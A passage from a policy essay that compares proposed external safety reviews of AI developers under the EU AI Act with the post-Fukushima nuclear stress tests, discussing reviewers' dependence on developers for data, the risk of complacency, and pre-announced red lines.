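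Reviewers' dependence on developers is a harder problem to solve. Nuclear regulators also took most of their data from operators, but they could shut a plant whose operator refused to cooperate. An institute with voluntary access may lose it by being too critical, and reviewers who get in with the institute's help face the same risk. The AI Office's formal requests are the best available remedy, but its early experience with OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that companies do not volunteer everything an investigator wants. The Commission's reporting template for serious incidents may encourage some frankness because, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. But only a developer can search its own training data, so reviewers would have to take part of any self-assessment on trust.

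A review might also do harm by making people complacent. Berlakovich wanted the nuclear tests to reassure people, but the flaws at Doel 3 came to light soon after the peer review report. If every AI developer passed a hurried review in 2027, a minister could cite it for years as proof that experts had examined the matter.

The nuclear stress tests reassured people, but they also led to flood walls, filtered vents and spare generators, most of which were eventually installed, though often late. Nuclear regulators, however, could order those upgrades. The AI Office could do something similar, whereas a review by the network would leave each developer free to ignore the findings. Governments could reduce this risk by announcing before the review which findings would stop a test programme or a release. At the 2025 Athens Roundtable, part of a series of meetings on AI policy, experts held closed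 sessions on how diplomats might agree on measurable and enforceable "red lines" of this kind, according to The Future Society (2026). Sarkozy promised to close any reactor that failed the stress tests, but the tests had no such red lines to define failure.
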